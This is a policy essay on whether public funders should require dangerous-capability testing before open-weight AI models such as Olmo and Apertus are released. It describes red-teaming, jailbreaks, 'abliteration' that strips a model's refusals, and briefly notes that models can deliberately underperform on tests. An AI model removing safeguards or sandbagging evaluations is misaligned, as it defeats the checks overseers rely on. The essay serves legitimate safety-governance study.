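# Safety testing as a grant condition for publicly funded open AI models

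## Grant conditions and dangerous-capability tests

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download and run on their own machines. Private companies build most of them, but public money pays for some. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports Olmo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. Swiss public universities built Apertus, and the European Union funds OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres. These projects aim to produce fully open models, the usual term for models released with their training data, code and recipe as well as their weights.

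Before releasing a new model, large AI companies usually test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They do this mostly under their own policies. A government, research council or foundation that funds an open model could require similar tests as a condition of the grant. Whether funders should do so depends on what conditions they can include in a grant and how much anyone can learn from testing a model that strangers will later modify.

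### How money reaches a developer, and on what terms

Public funders have more control under some funding arrangements than others. With a procurement contract, a government buys property or services for its own use, so it can specify a test as it would any other feature of its purchase. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, and the agency usually has little involvement after it has paid. The U.S. Code's *Using cooperative agreements* provides an option in between, the cooperative agreement, for when an agency wants to support a public purpose but expects "substantial involvement" in the work. Agency scientists who already take part in such a project could run some of the tests themselves.

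A funder can also offer a prize, which pays out when an entrant meets published rules, or a compute award, which gives time on a supercomputer instead of money. Prize rules can make a test a condition of winning, and an operator that hands out machine time in instalments can hold back the next instalment until the test is done. A developer may have several of these arrangements at once, from funders that never compare their terms.

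In the United States, the terms of a competitive federal grant start with the agency's call for applications, called a "notice of funding opportunity" (NOFO). *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) explains that each notice sets out the programme's purpose, who may apply, how reviewers will judge applications and what winners may not do. The award then binds the winner to those terms, and the agency can rarely add new ones afterwards.

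In 2023 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials grants to buy crime-fighting equipment such as security cameras. Some officials used the cameras to track tenants with facial recognition and to collect footage of lease violations to justify evictions. Members of Congress asked the department to intervene, but the officials had broken no rule, so the department could only ban automated surveillance in future grants. A funder that wants an AI model tested faces the same constraint. It has to decide on the test before it issues the call for proposals, which may be years before the model's weights exist.

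Few American funders have made safety testing, or anything like it, a condition of a grant. Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices that non-defence agencies posted between 2009 and 2024. Of these, 407 funded AI work or encouraged grantees to use AI, and only nine of the 407 set explicit conditions on that work or use. The count leaves out NSF and the National Institutes of Health, which probably post their notices elsewhere, so it misses many of the notices most likely to pay for a model. Still, the low count is consistent with national policy. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which writes the government's grant rules, required agencies to manage the risks of the AI they use themselves, but expressly exempted grants. The 2025 policy that replaced this one does not cover grants either.

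A testing requirement could take four forms, which differ a lot in how much they ask of the recipient.

A funder can ask applicants to submit a plan for handling a hazard. In a call for indoor maps made with lasers, the National Institute of Standards and Technology expected applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely, but it did not repeat this in the scoring criteria, so applicants had to guess how much it counted. A plan takes little effort to write and shows whether the applicant has thought about the problem, but the applicant doesn't have to follow it unless the award makes it binding.

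A grant can require the recipient to certify that it follows a named rule. The State Department's human rights bureau, for instance, requires applicants using AI to comply with federal principles on AI. Certification will not lead to a dangerous-capability test unless the rule requires one. Witnesses also told Congress that certification can delay applicants or shut them out.

A grant can require the recipient to deliver a report of results, or the product itself. In a 2018 call for AI tools against human trafficking, the National Institute of Justice required winners to deliver their prototypes at the end of the award for third-party auditing. Of the conditions Bateyko and Levy describe, this comes closest to testing what the grant paid for. But with an open-weight model, a report due at the end of the award may arrive after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

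A **release gate** bars the recipient from publishing the weights until one party has run a specified test and another has accepted the result. None of the nine calls includes one, though companies sometimes impose one on themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives that company's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners examined the model first, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

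A gate is the strongest of the four and the hardest to draft, because the award has to say which test counts, who judges the result and how long the judge may take. A gate also needs some means of enforcement. US agencies can recover money from grantees who stray from the stated goals, but according to Bateyko and Levy they rarely do, so a gate probably gets much of its force from the funder's ability to withhold later payments.

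### What a dangerous-capability test can show

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model gives real help with serious harm, such as building weapons or attacking computer systems. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares the harm to a gate reached by ladder. Money, materials and expertise are the rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones. A model may explain uranium enrichment, for example, but it does not supply centrifuges. The same model might therefore help a trained team with a laboratory a good deal and a novice hardly at all, so a test result means little unless the testers specify which user and which harm they had in mind.

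Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a Tsinghua University thesis, sorts current testing practice into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Zhang also quotes a warning that applies to all three. Machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

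Most automated assessments are question sets, and some are multi-step computer tasks. One of the best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about laboratory problems. Question sets are quick to run and easy to repeat, so they can be used to compare models. They measure a model's knowledge but not whether a person could use it. Models can also deliberately underperform on them.

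In red-teaming, experts play the part of an attacker and probe the model by hand. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this lets them follow up on promising answers. The result depends heavily on who the testers are and what tools they use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that testers usually stop as soon as harmful text appears, without checking whether anyone could act on it, and rarely check what a motivated person could have found by searching the web.

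Limited time and access also hinder outside testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic. Companies worry, among other things, that testers with deeper access could leak trade secrets. A developer that is about to publish its weights, data and training recipe has much less to protect, so outside testing of a fully open model should be easier to arrange.

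Human uplift trials measure the effect on people directly. Some participants get the model, others get only the internet, and both groups attempt the same tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If the people without it score zero and those with it succeed, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third arm in which the model works alone, to show whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

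Two trials from February 2026 show how much the choice of task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better working alone, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

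Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, though the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

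*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong DNA fragments. The trial therefore does not show that hands-on skill is the real barrier or that chatbots can't supply it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but a funder should not apply its result to newer ones.

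If a model's release depends on a trial, the award should also state which error is worse, missing a real danger or raising a false alarm. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference, but their uncertainty range for finishing the core sequence runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Vaccaro and colleagues would have researchers fix in advance the smallest effect worth worrying about, and call a model reassuring only if the trial rules that effect out. Their example is a fivefold increase, which Hong's trial rules out for its participants and tasks, though it does not rule out a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the usual 5% significance level and lenient corrections because they consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a much stricter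 level, 0.5%, for any new claim that AI caused an effect. That guards better against false alarms, but with the same number of participants it will miss more real effects.

### Why open weights change the test

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and patch or withdraw the model if it discovers a hazard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that open weights spread quickly and irreversibly, and that people have already adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The main safeguard inside a model is its training to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Tse and colleagues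 note that ordinary, well-meant adaptation sometimes unintentionally erodes refusals, which matters for public models because funders generally want people to adapt them.

Refusal tests only partly measure how dangerous an open model could be. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is useful for judging the model as released, but it is little help in judging what the weights could do if someone trained the refusals out, which is why the report also covers biological, chemical and cyber capabilities separately.

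To find out what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards, testers need to test a copy with its trained refusals removed, which they keep secure and never publish. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get it to do. They also recommend a lower danger threshold than for an equally capable closed model, because one skilled team can strip the safeguards and post the result for unskilled people to download.

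How much a dangerous test result should count depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and public information already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) built a framework around this idea, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the new weights add, estimates how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

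A trial whose control group has only the internet measures what AI adds, but a funder deciding on one more open model needs to know what that model adds. The control group should therefore have the best open model anyone can already download. Most uplift trials do not make this more demanding comparison. OpenAI made a similar one, using test scores, before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to Zhang's Tsinghua thesis, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's closed frontier model, on a test of practical biology knowledge. Leading Chinese open models did about as well, yet OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Experts disagree about how much weight a funder should give to marginal risk, but the comparison is worth making either way.

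### One project, from call to release

Suppose a national research council offers money and supercomputer time for an open language model that works well in the country's minority languages. In the call for applications, the council can ask each applicant for a testing plan and a matching budget, since a question set costs far less than a laboratory trial. In the award, it can specify the harms to test for, the tester, the person who accepts the result and the deadline for deciding. A public laboratory might do the testing, as Swiss state laboratories did for Apertus.

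The third comes before training starts, when the team chooses its data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained without hazardous material resist later attempts to add dangerous abilities much better than models patched after training, although a user can still give such a model the missing information. The council can ask to review the choice of data while it is still easy to change. During training, the team can run question sets on partly trained copies, and the supercomputer's operator can require the scores before granting the next block of computing hours.

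The test that controls release takes place when the model is finished and the weights are still private. The tester runs the question sets on a version of the model with its safeguards removed and compares the scores with those of the best open models already available. If the new model is far behind, Tse and colleagues would ask for little more than a simplified evaluation. If it matches or beats them, the council can require expert red-teaming, and perhaps an uplift trial, before anyone publishes the weights. After publication, the council can still ask for a report on how people use the model, or for a new test when better methods appear, but a bad result then can only change the terms of the next award.

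## Olmo and the US award from NSF and NVIDIA

In August 2025 NSF and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that they would pay the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes Olmo, to build a series of fully open AI models for American scientists. NSF committed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million. The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), and "multimodal" means that the models handle images, graphs and tables as well as text. Neither NSF's call for proposals nor its extra terms for projects of this size require Ai2 to test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm.

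According to NSF, Ai2 will train the models on scientific data and literature so that researchers can work through papers faster, write code and better predict what proteins do. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) adds that the institute is working on models that can plan, use tools and act on their own. Scientists want these abilities, and testers check for much the same ones when they assess a model for biological or cyber misuse. That overlap doesn't make today's Olmo models dangerous, but it gives a funder a reason to ask whether they become dangerous as they improve.

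### The call for proposals

HigherGov, a website that tracks government awards, links OMAI to a call that NSF posted in March 2023. *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023) invited proposals for research infrastructure costing between $20 million and $100 million, in any field NSF supports. The call does not mention artificial intelligence. It requires applicants to use American iron and steel and winners to credit NSF aloud in news interviews, and it lists whom to consult about fieldwork in Antarctica. NSF wrote the call for all kinds of equipment, which is probably why it has no rule on what a language model can do.

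The call covers risk, but mostly risk to the project. Each applicant had to submit a project execution plan setting out the scope, cost, schedule and management of the work. Reviewers judged how well the plan handled foreseeable risks, which in context means things like delay and overspending, and NSF and the applicant had to agree on the plan before any award. A reviewer of an AI proposal could still have asked about misuse, but NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone did.

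Full proposals were due in December 2023, and the award runs from August 2025 to July 2030. A model that Ai2 releases in the last year will therefore come from a project planned more than six years earlier. The call's section on programme-specific terms, however, contains only "TBD" and a note that the programme officer will set terms to suit the award's complexity. NSF could have added a testing requirement at that point, even though the call had not mentioned one.

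Whether the award required safety testing is not public. The award record, NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, gives the abstract, amounts and dates. A second record, NSF's *Governing Cooperative Agreement*, covers the same period and is worth one dollar, so it is apparently the umbrella for the main award. Neither record includes the text of an agreement. NSF counts the winning proposal as part of the award, so it could hold Ai2 to any safety tests promised there. Neither organisation mentioned such a promise when it announced the project, and the announcements don't describe any terms attached to NVIDIA's share.

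### What NSF's terms cover

NSF does not require recipients under this call to release what they build. Applicants had to explain how researchers would get access to the infrastructure, but Ai2 itself chose to publish everything. Ai2 (2025) describes its models as released with all the components needed to analyse, modify or fine-tune them, or to retrain them from scratch. NSF has a narrower right under its *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026), which apply to projects of this size. A recipient must be able to transfer its software designs and documentation on request, partly so that NSF can show them to competitors if it reopens the project to bids.

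The purpose of OMAI is open release, so a bad test result could put Ai2 in an awkward position. NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions (CA-FATC)* (2024) requires written approval for a change in a project's objectives. Withholding one model probably wouldn't count as such a change, but withholding a whole line of models might. A testing condition would help Ai2 by establishing in advance that a bad result is a legitimate reason not to publish.

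NSF expects a project report every year, at least 90 days before the budget period ends. A final report and a summary for the public are due within 120 days after the award ends. If a report is late, NSF delays the next instalment. The reports list accomplishments, participants, publications and products, and NSF may add site visits and periodic reviews. This reporting system works well enough for a building or a large instrument, but Ai2 released seven models and tools under OMAI between November 2025 and March 2026, so most of its releases would be public before the next annual report.

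The security rule in the 2026 terms is more specific. Within 90 days of the start of an award, the recipient must send NSF a written summary of its computer security programme, which NSF then discusses with the recipient. The summary should cover risk assessment, safeguards, staff training and breach response, and include the recipient's criteria for judging whether the programme works. The rule is meant to keep intruders out of the project's systems, which matters for weights that Ai2 has not yet published, but it does not address whether a published model could help an intruder get into other systems. NSF could use almost the same wording to ask a model developer for a summary of its dangerous-capability testing, with criteria, within the same 90 days.

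The 2024 general terms have 66 articles, none with a heading about AI models. Several cover research ethics, including responsible conduct of research, animal welfare, human subjects, work with recombinant DNA, and life-sciences research that someone could misuse. The biology articles belong to a separate system of biosafety rules for laboratory research, and training a model on published papers involves no laboratory. The article on human subjects is more likely to come up. If Ai2 used award money to run an uplift trial, the article would apply because the trial needs human participants.

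NSF's *Award Terms and Conditions* lists four editions of its general terms newer than the 2024 edition, the latest from July 2026. The May 2025 edition was current when OMAI began. The 2024 list is therefore a guide to the kind of duty that NSF imposes, but later editions may differ in detail.

### What Ai2 has released

Ai2's web page *NSF OMAI* lists the project's releases so far. The main one is Olmo 3, a family of text models from November 2025. Ai2 then released Molmo 2, which analyses images and video, and a set of coding agents, which are models that write and change software with some independence. Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters, followed in March 2026. The computing cluster that the award paid for came online in May 2026, so models trained entirely on it are likely to come later.

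The project page and Ai2's May 2026 account describe what the models do well, such as Olmo Hybrid matching earlier models with much less training data. Neither describes any safety tests, whether of refusals or dangerous capabilities. Both are short public summaries rather than technical reports, so the omission doesn't mean that Ai2 ran no such tests. But a taxpayer can't learn from them whether anyone has checked the models for biological or cyber misuse, or what they found. Requiring Ai2 to publish its results as a grant condition would fix that, even without any power to stop a release.

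Ai2 reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 beats the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key benchmarks. Results like this suggest that a stronger grant condition that exempted small models from testing would soon let through models as capable as those it was meant to catch, even though small models are cheaper to build and usually weaker. Funders can avoid this problem by comparing a new model's test scores with those of existing open models, as the previous section described.

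"Release" is also a vague word for a project like this. Olmo 3 comes in several versions, including a base model, one that follows instructions and one that reasons at length before it answers. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. It estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work, and it wants other laboratories to reuse that work too. According to GrantEngine's copy of the award abstract, Ai2 will also keep the models up to date with recent scientific publications.

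A release gate would have to specify which of these must wait for testing. If it covered only the finished assistant, Ai2 could publish a nearly identical base model without waiting, but covering every checkpoint would delay the sharing that NSF is paying for. A workable rule might be to test the most capable version of each model family, hold back the related weights until the results are in, and release data and code as usual. An update would need a new test only if it clearly raised the model's scores. Data can be sensitive in some fields, so Ai2 and NSF would want to agree on exceptions.

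### How other US grants treat AI

The lack of a testing rule in NSF's call is normal for US grants. For the count described in the previous section, Bateyko and Levy downloaded notices from Grants.gov, the government's central grants website, three times between September 2023 and January 2025. About half of the 80,246 records there fitted the study. They searched the full text of these for 13 terms from the government's definitions of AI, such as "machine learning", "foundation model" and "model weight", and found 633 notices. After reading the matches by hand and removing irrelevant ones, such as AI terms in boilerplate appendices, they kept 407, or about 1% of the notices searched.

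Most of the 407 had little to do with building a model. The agency asked for an AI tool as a main result in only 60. Another 124 funded research on AI or its uses, 108 paid for education or training, and six encouraged business partnerships. In the other 109, the agency only suggested AI as a tool for some other goal, such as spotting tenants at risk of eviction.

The nine notices with conditions on AI either required applicants to disclose something or restricted how they could use AI. The Library of Congress, for example, barred winners from using generative AI to write teaching materials, and the Environmental Protection Agency would not pay for "black box concepts" like machine learning in a programme on water pollution. Bateyko and Levy trace the restrictions to worries about intellectual property, explaining an algorithm's predictions, and whether the agency had staff able to judge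 AI proposals. None of these reasons concerns misuse of a published model. Bateyko and Levy also point out that leaving out AI conditions can be sensible when AI plays only a small part in a project. That reasoning doesn't apply to OMAI, because the project's purpose is to build AI models.

Their method would have missed OMAI even if the data had included NSF's notices, because the 2023 call that led to the $75 million award for language models contains none of the 13 search terms. A government testing rule that applied to "AI funding opportunities" would also have missed the call. A rule that applied whenever a recipient plans to publish a model's weights would have covered Ai2, whatever the title of the call.

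The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has proposed a broader fix in *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*. It recommends that applicants disclose their plans to use AI, with more detail for high-risk uses. The Office of Management and Budget would change the government-wide grant rules to require AI risk assessments before an award. Agencies would put AI experts on their review panels and monitor projects afterwards. Congress would require agencies to cut off money when a recipient breaks the AI terms repeatedly or seriously.

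The memo is mainly about recipients who buy or use AI, like the housing officials with their cameras, and it does not propose dangerous-capability tests. Some of its proposals would apply easily to a project like OMAI. A risk assessment before the award would have come while Ai2 could still budget for tests, and an expert on the panel could have told NSF which tests made sense. The enforcement proposals apply less well, because cutting off money can stop a city from using a faulty system but can't recall published weights.

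The memo also has a useful warning about tests. The National Institute of Justice once ran a prize challenge to forecast which people would commit new crimes, and researchers argued that its scoring rewarded trivial solutions that exploited the metric but could never work in practice. A funder that releases money when a model scores below a set threshold on a question set would create a similar incentive. Ai2 has no obvious wish to cheat, but any developer under a deadline will be tempted to run the easiest version of a test. The condition should specify how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities.

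### The voluntary federal testing framework

In 2026, the federal government began to set up its own tests, separate from grants. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the White House finished the resulting framework by its deadline in early August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks and that companies take part by choice.

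According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order has a small group of national security officials build classified benchmarks for advanced cyber abilities. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get the model. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards independently.

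Olmo is almost certainly outside the White House framework for testing AI models. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, cites people familiar with the framework who said that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models from US companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported that open models would be exempt. The government has not publicly confirmed the details. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document.

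The exemption probably makes little difference for Olmo, because a 7-billion-parameter research model is unlikely to reach a threshold meant for the strongest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The framework also tests only for cyberattack capabilities, so it would miss a model that was weak at hacking but unusually good at biology, which is the more likely problem for a project that trains models on scientific literature. The exemption matters more for larger open models, including those from NVIDIA, which Ramkumar names as one of the developers it covers.

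Federal AI-risk policy leaves out grants and the framework reportedly leaves out open models, so a term in the award is the main way the federal government can require safety testing of a model like Olmo. The current administration may not want to add one. Its AI Action Plan treats leading open models as a national goal, and officials who have just exempted them from one set of tests are unlikely to add another through NSF. But a modest condition would be easier to defend than a general rule, because NSF would be setting terms for its own money and private developers would not have to do anything.

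### How NSF could still add a test

Agencies can rarely add terms once an award has begun, but NSF pays for OMAI in instalments. As of June 2026, it had committed about $18.1 million of the $75 million, according to the award record. NSF's July 2026 terms apply to new agreements and to "funding amendments to existing cooperative agreements", so they apply when NSF adds money to OMAI after that date. NSF could therefore apply a testing term to Ai2 without a new competition, by putting it in the next edition of its terms or in the amendment itself.

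A programme officer has less power between instalments. Under the 2024 terms, the officer could request extra work only if it was within the scope of the award, and could not suggest changes that altered the award's cost or length. Asking Ai2 to run a free question set and send in the scores might fit within those limits, but demanding an eight-week laboratory trial would not.

The remaining instalments matter more because this programme does not accept renewal proposals. Section 1's fallback, in which a bad result changes the terms of the next award, is available only if Ai2 seeks money from another part of NSF. NSF will have made its last payment under this award by July 2030.

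NSF would also need someone to do the testing, since it operates no laboratories. Ai2 could hire an outside evaluator, but NSF must approve any contract above $250,000 that was not in the original budget. The project may have contingency money, which NSF allows for known risks but not for major changes of scope. If NSF had thought of a test in 2023, it could have gone into the budget, but adding one now means taking money from other planned work or persuading NSF or NVIDIA to pay more.

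## Apertus and the Swiss state laboratories that tested it

Unlike NSF, the Swiss government runs its own laboratories, and two of them examined the newest version of Apertus before its release. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, build this family of fully open language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Each version comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.0 came out in September 2025, and version 1.5, which also handles images and audio, came out in July 2026. No funder appears to have asked for the safety tests. The team chose to run them and decided whether the results should stop the release.

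### Who pays for Apertus

The money comes through the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme that ETH Zurich and EPFL lead. According to its website, the initiative began in December 2023 with more than 10 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train AI models) on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. It also received 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes. This is federal money, and it covers 2025 to 2028 according to *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, from the ETH Board, which supervises the ETH Domain. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* says that industry partners and donors also contribute.

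Much of the support for Apertus is computing time, and both technical reports credit a grant from CSCS. In the version 1.0 report, Hernández-Cano and co-workers estimate that the main training run of the 70-billion-parameter model used about 6 million GPU hours. The version 1.5 project had an allocation of 9 million.

CSCS is unusually close to the work it funds. Its engineers tuned the training runs and are listed as contributors, so a testing condition from CSCS would partly bind its own staff. A condition from the ETH Board would come from a body less involved in the work. The initiative also runs competitions for other large projects, and EPFL describes the 2026 awards as one-year grants that can exceed 500,000 GPU hours. Because these grants are so short, CSCS has frequent chances to ask for test results.

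In *Apertus*, the technical report on version 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) don't mention a funder's demand for safety tests. They explain the tests by noting that anyone can train away an open model's refusals. They add that safety tests differ from performance tests because a single harm that is both likely and severe should be enough to block a release. EU law probably didn't require the tests either, since the larger model's training compute fell below the systemic-risk threshold.

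### From spot tests to a review that can block release

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a fairly light procedure for version 1.0. The team ran standard benchmarks, then did manual "spot-testing" of the models on a few topics: weapons, military tactics, medical misinformation, false claims about private people, and disinformation in languages with little training data.

To test for weapons risks, the team first asked a jailbroken copy of the model for instructions for making a weapon at home. It returned fragments, with ingredients that would worry a member of the public, but nothing more useful than other quickly available sources. The team then gave it instructions that experts know to be dangerous and asked what would happen. The model never identified any of them as a possible weapon and gave only generic safety warnings. The team found nothing on any topic that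 would have justified a delay. In its account, the team names no outside testers and gives no rule for what would have happened after a bad result.

The procedure for version 1.5 is much closer to a release gate. The team first trains the model to behave safely in ordinary use, then runs benchmarks, and finally manually reviews every release candidate (a model it might publish). The safety and security lead writes up the review with a recommendation for whoever decides on release. Xu and colleagues call this review "blocking" and chose its topics to cover most of the risks in two published lists, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the industry group MLCommons.

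For tests that assume a malicious user, the team examines both the release candidate and an "abliterated" copy of it. Abliteration removes refusals without the expense of retraining, by finding and deleting the pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing. With the unmodified version, testers play a malicious user who pretends to have an innocent interest and keeps asking over several conversations.

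The review covers five languages: English, German, French, Italian, and Serbian in Cyrillic script. The team included Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it and the training data contains much less of it. Most of the problems appeared there. In the other four languages, the models consistently warned users about harmful health advice and almost always rejected a made-up lawsuit against a real person. They did both less reliably in Serbian, and they also refused weapons questions less often. The team judged none of this serious enough to stop the release, but an English-only test would have missed these problems. The five languages are a small share of the more than 1,000 in the training data.

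The abliterated copies gave realistic-looking weapons recipes, but none was complete enough to follow at home or went beyond what is on the web. The team found no useful military information in its test cases. It also used cases drawn from Swiss Supreme Court rulings to check whether the models would help someone commit sexual abuse, especially of children. Version 1.5 refused more often than 1.0, and the abliterated copy was no more compliant than abliterated models of the same size that anyone can already download. That last comparison measures marginal risk directly, and a funder could ask for it on every topic.

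### The outside testers

Three organisations outside the project had early access to the release candidates, and the team also offered outside evaluators the abliterated copies.

Spiez Laboratory, part of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, examined Apertus's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities. The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence procurement agency armasuisse, assessed the model's overall risk. Both belong to the Federal Department of Defence, Civil Protection and Sport. The third tester, the private company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, assessed whether the model would help with hacking.

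Government laboratories are a sensible choice for this work. In the version 1.0 tests, the jailbroken model listed ingredients that would seem credible to the general public, but only a specialist could judge whether such a recipe would work. A state laboratory that deals with these hazards already has those specialists, can keep sensitive findings confidential, and has no product to sell.

The laboratories are not entirely detached from the project, though. EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes the long-term goal as a "sovereign AI infrastructure", and a federal laboratory might hesitate to criticise a national project in public. There is no sign that this happened, but outsiders can't check because the technical report doesn't include either laboratory's conclusions.

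Xu and colleagues give the most detail on Orange Cyberdefense, which found the model of limited use for attacks, clearly weaker than other common open-weight models, and too unreliable at producing structured output to automate an attack. For the Cyber-Defence Campus, they say only that the team judged none of the reported findings to increase risk. They say that Spiez Laboratory had access to the model, but not what it found.

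They also don't say who paid the testers. Their acknowledgements credit only the CSCS grant and some separate funding for two researchers. The two federal laboratories probably did the work on their own budgets, as an in-kind contribution. It is less clear whether Orange Cyberdefense charged a fee or worked for free to gain experience or publicity. A funder that used the Apertus grant to estimate the cost of such tests could easily conclude, wrongly, that they cost nothing.

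In addition to the outside safety tests, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations checked a month before release whether the models were ready to run in practice. One company, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that let the larger model ask another program for information and then invent the reply instead of waiting for it. These organisations found some problems that the team's own testing had missed, which is a good argument for giving outsiders the weights early.

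### What the scores mean

The team published two scores that bear on misuse. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. HarmBench sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. Xu and colleagues compared Apertus with three other open models:

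| Model | WMDP accuracy | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 8 billion | 51.4% | 35.2% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 53.5% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion | 54.9% | 31.9% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | 56.7% | 29.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 49.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 45.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The larger model scored 56.7% on WMDP, where each question has four options and guessing would score about 25%. It knows a fair amount of the material but is far from expert. The score is based on the probability the model gives to each option, so the model has little chance to refuse. WMDP is therefore a better guide to what an open-weight model knows than refusal tests are.

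The comparison with Llama 3.3 is the most reassuring result. Llama 3.3, from the US company Meta, has been available for download since 2024 and scores slightly higher than either Apertus model, so on this measure Apertus adds almost nothing to what was already available. The table leaves out the strongest open models of 2026, but that hardly matters because Apertus only matches an older model.

Like any question set, WMDP doesn't show whether the knowledge would help anyone cause harm. Scores also don't simply rise with general ability. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beats the smaller Apertus model on tool use and long documents but scores almost 8 points lower on WMDP.

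Cleaning the training data evidently did not remove this knowledge. Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company that supported the project, says the team filtered out personal data and "other undesired content" before training. The safety filters that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list cover websites that opted out, personal information and toxic language. None of these filters targets chemistry or virology, and ordinary scientific text would pass all three.

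HarmBench tests how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. The smaller model complied with 26.5% of them overall. It complied 1.3% of the time when testers asked plainly, and 31.5% of the time when they used a jailbreak that people had written to get around refusals. The overall rate is close to the jailbreak rate because the benchmark tries about five jailbreaks for every plain request. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to get harmful help by accident, but someone who copies a known jailbreak has a good chance of getting it.

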